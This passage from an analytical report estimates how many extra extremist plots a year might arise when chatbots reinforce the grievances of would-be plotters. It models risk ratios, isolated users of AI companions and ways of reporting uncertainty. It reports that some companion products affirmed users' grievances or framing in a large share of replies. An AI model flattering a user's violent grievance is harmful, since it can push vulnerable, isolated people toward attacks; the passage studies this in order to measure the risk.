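Three values for each of three inputs give 27 combinations, few enough to list in full. If all are equally likely, the median is 1.25 extra plots, and 21 of the 27 results lie between 0.125 and 6.25. The only three higher results, 10, 15 and 25, all have an RR of 3. They pull the average up to 3.25, more than twice the median. Someone adding up expected harm over many years should use the average, though the median might suit planning for a typical year.

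Treating the combinations as equally likely is a simplification, and the inputs may not be independent. An isolated person may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, more likely to choose one that agrees with him, and more affected by what it writes. Combinations of high values would then be more common than in the list.

### Isolated companion users

A single middle case does not show this group separately. Suppose that five of the 50 plotters are isolated people who use an AI companion. That is 10 per cent, compared with the 4 per cent of American adults who use chatbots for companionship, and it assumes that would-be plotters are lonelier than most people. Suppose also that 80 per cent of them discuss their grievance with the companion, and that it reinforces the grievance of 45 per cent of those who do, in line with the replies from Replika and Nomi. Finally, suppose that their RR is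 2.

The five plotters then account for 5 × 0.8 × 0.45 × 1 = 1.8 extra plots. The other 45, with the middle-case inputs, account for 1.35. The total is 3.15 extra plots instead of 1.5, and the five, a tenth of the plotters, account for more than half of it.

The RR is higher because, without the companion, these people would have had nobody to encourage them, though they would also have had nobody to object. The companion may also sometimes restrain them, as Chail's may have done.

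The result depends heavily on the product. Character.ai, also a companion, accepted the user's framing without challenge in about 21 per cent of its replies. With an *r* of 0.2 instead of 0.45, the five would account for 0.8 extra plots instead of 1.8.

The 18 per cent completion rate may not apply to the 1.8 extra plots, because a person who tells only an AI companion about a plot leaves no public trace for the police to find. At 18 per cent, these plots would lead to about 0.3 completed attacks, and at 58 per cent, to about one.

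### Comparing the cases with what is known

Each case predicts the share of plotters who will have had a chatbot reinforce their grievance, including those who would have plotted anyway. The share is about one in 180 in the low case, 4.5 out of 51.5 (9 per cent) in the middle case, and 37.5 out of 75 (half) in the high case.

Assuming one attacker for each of the 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, the low estimate predicts one such person every four years, the middle estimate about four a year, and the high estimate 22 or 23 a year. Of the three cases examined earlier, only Chail's contains evidence that a chatbot encouraged the attacker, and that was in Britain in 2021. The high estimate could be right only if investigators had missed or kept quiet about nearly all of these conversations. For the middle estimate to be right, they must have missed most of about four a year, which is quite possible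 because police seldom need evidence of encouragement to convict someone. The known cases therefore count against the high estimate but can't distinguish the middle one from the low one.

The plots collected by ICCT are a poor test, because ICCT looked for cases where plotters used a chatbot to help with planning. Its list would include a plotter who asked only for technical information but omit one who asked only for approval.

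Security services don't report anything like a 50 per cent increase either. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and concluded that the threat was persistent rather than fundamentally transformed. This is only weak evidence against the high case. Most of the reports came out in 2025, when fewer people used chatbots, and they assess the overall threat rather than counting plots.

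The EU's figures could also miss the people most likely to be affected. Europol keeps no statistics on what officials call nihilistic violent extremism, which is violence for its own sake, mostly by young people who meet online. Bartjan Wegter, the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, told Cook that such incidents had been increasing for two to three years. If chatbots contributed to some of these incidents, the number of recorded terrorist attacks could stay the same or fall while the harm increased. But the young people's online networks could equally explain the whole increase.

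### Errors to look for

Three mistakes are easy to make with these numbers, and all of them can turn the middle case into a reassuring one.

- Discounting twice for the same reason. The input *e* already leaves out everyone who never raises a grievance. If someone then multiplies by a tenth because persuasive openings are rare in everyday use, the middle case falls from 1.5 extra plots to 0.15. The same thing happens with completed attacks if someone uses the 18 per cent rate and then applies a further discount because online plotters are less successful.
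- Applying an average user's discount to sympathisers. In the bell-curve calculation, covert persuasion raised the number of plotters from 50 to 59, which looks like an RR of 1.18. With that RR, the middle case gives about 0.5 extra plots. But that result comes from ordinary voters who mostly hadn't raised the subject, so it doesn't fit a man who asks a chatbot to confirm that violence is justified.
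- Treating missing evidence as zero. No study has shown that chatbots increase anyone's risk of plotting, and someone might therefore set RR to 1, which makes the estimate zero whatever the other inputs are. But no study could have detected the increase in the middle case. With 50 plots in an average year, chance alone moves the total by about seven in either direction. It would take about 90 years of data to tell 51.5 from 50 reliably, even if nothing else changed. An increase to 75 would probably be visible within a year or two if other conditions stayed the same, so a lack of visible change is evidence against a large effect but not against a small one.

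Someone could also overestimate the harm by using the 0.36 SD result as a guide to RR, which would give an RR of 5.6 and almost 14 extra plots even with middling values for the other inputs. Setting RR to 3 just because nobody has ruled it out is no better than setting it to 1.

### How to report the result

A single number such as "1.5 extra plots a year" would suggest far more knowledge than anyone has. A fuller statement could read:

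In a country with 50 extremist plots a year without chatbots, chatbots that reinforce existing grievances might add about 1.5 plots a year, or 3 per cent. Plausible inputs give between 0.025 and 25 extra plots a year. After subtracting plots that chatbots might prevent, the middle estimate is 0.75, with a range from a small decrease to an increase of 24. In the middle case, between 0.1 and 0.4 of the net extra plots would end in a completed attack. The result depends mainly on how much reinforcement raises a person's risk of plotting, which nobody has measured. The estimate excludes help with planning and people who had no grievance before they used a chatbot.

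The statement includes the outcome and the starting rate, so a reader with better figures for a real country can use those instead. The percentage is more useful than the count for this purpose, because it doesn't depend on the invented 50. The range shows only what follows from the chosen inputs, and the true value could lie outside it. It isn't a confidence interval, which would describe sampling uncertainty.

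The table of inputs belongs next to the statement, with the assumed values marked. Readers can then disagree with a particular number and see what difference it makes. A developer whose chatbot reinforces only 5 per cent of such users can replace 0.2 with 0.05, and the middle case falls from 1.5 extra plots to 0.375. A critic who thinks isolated users matter more can add them as a separate group. If two people agree on *e* and *r* but still disagree about the estimate, they disagree about RR, and more evidence about how often chatbots give bad replies won't settle that.
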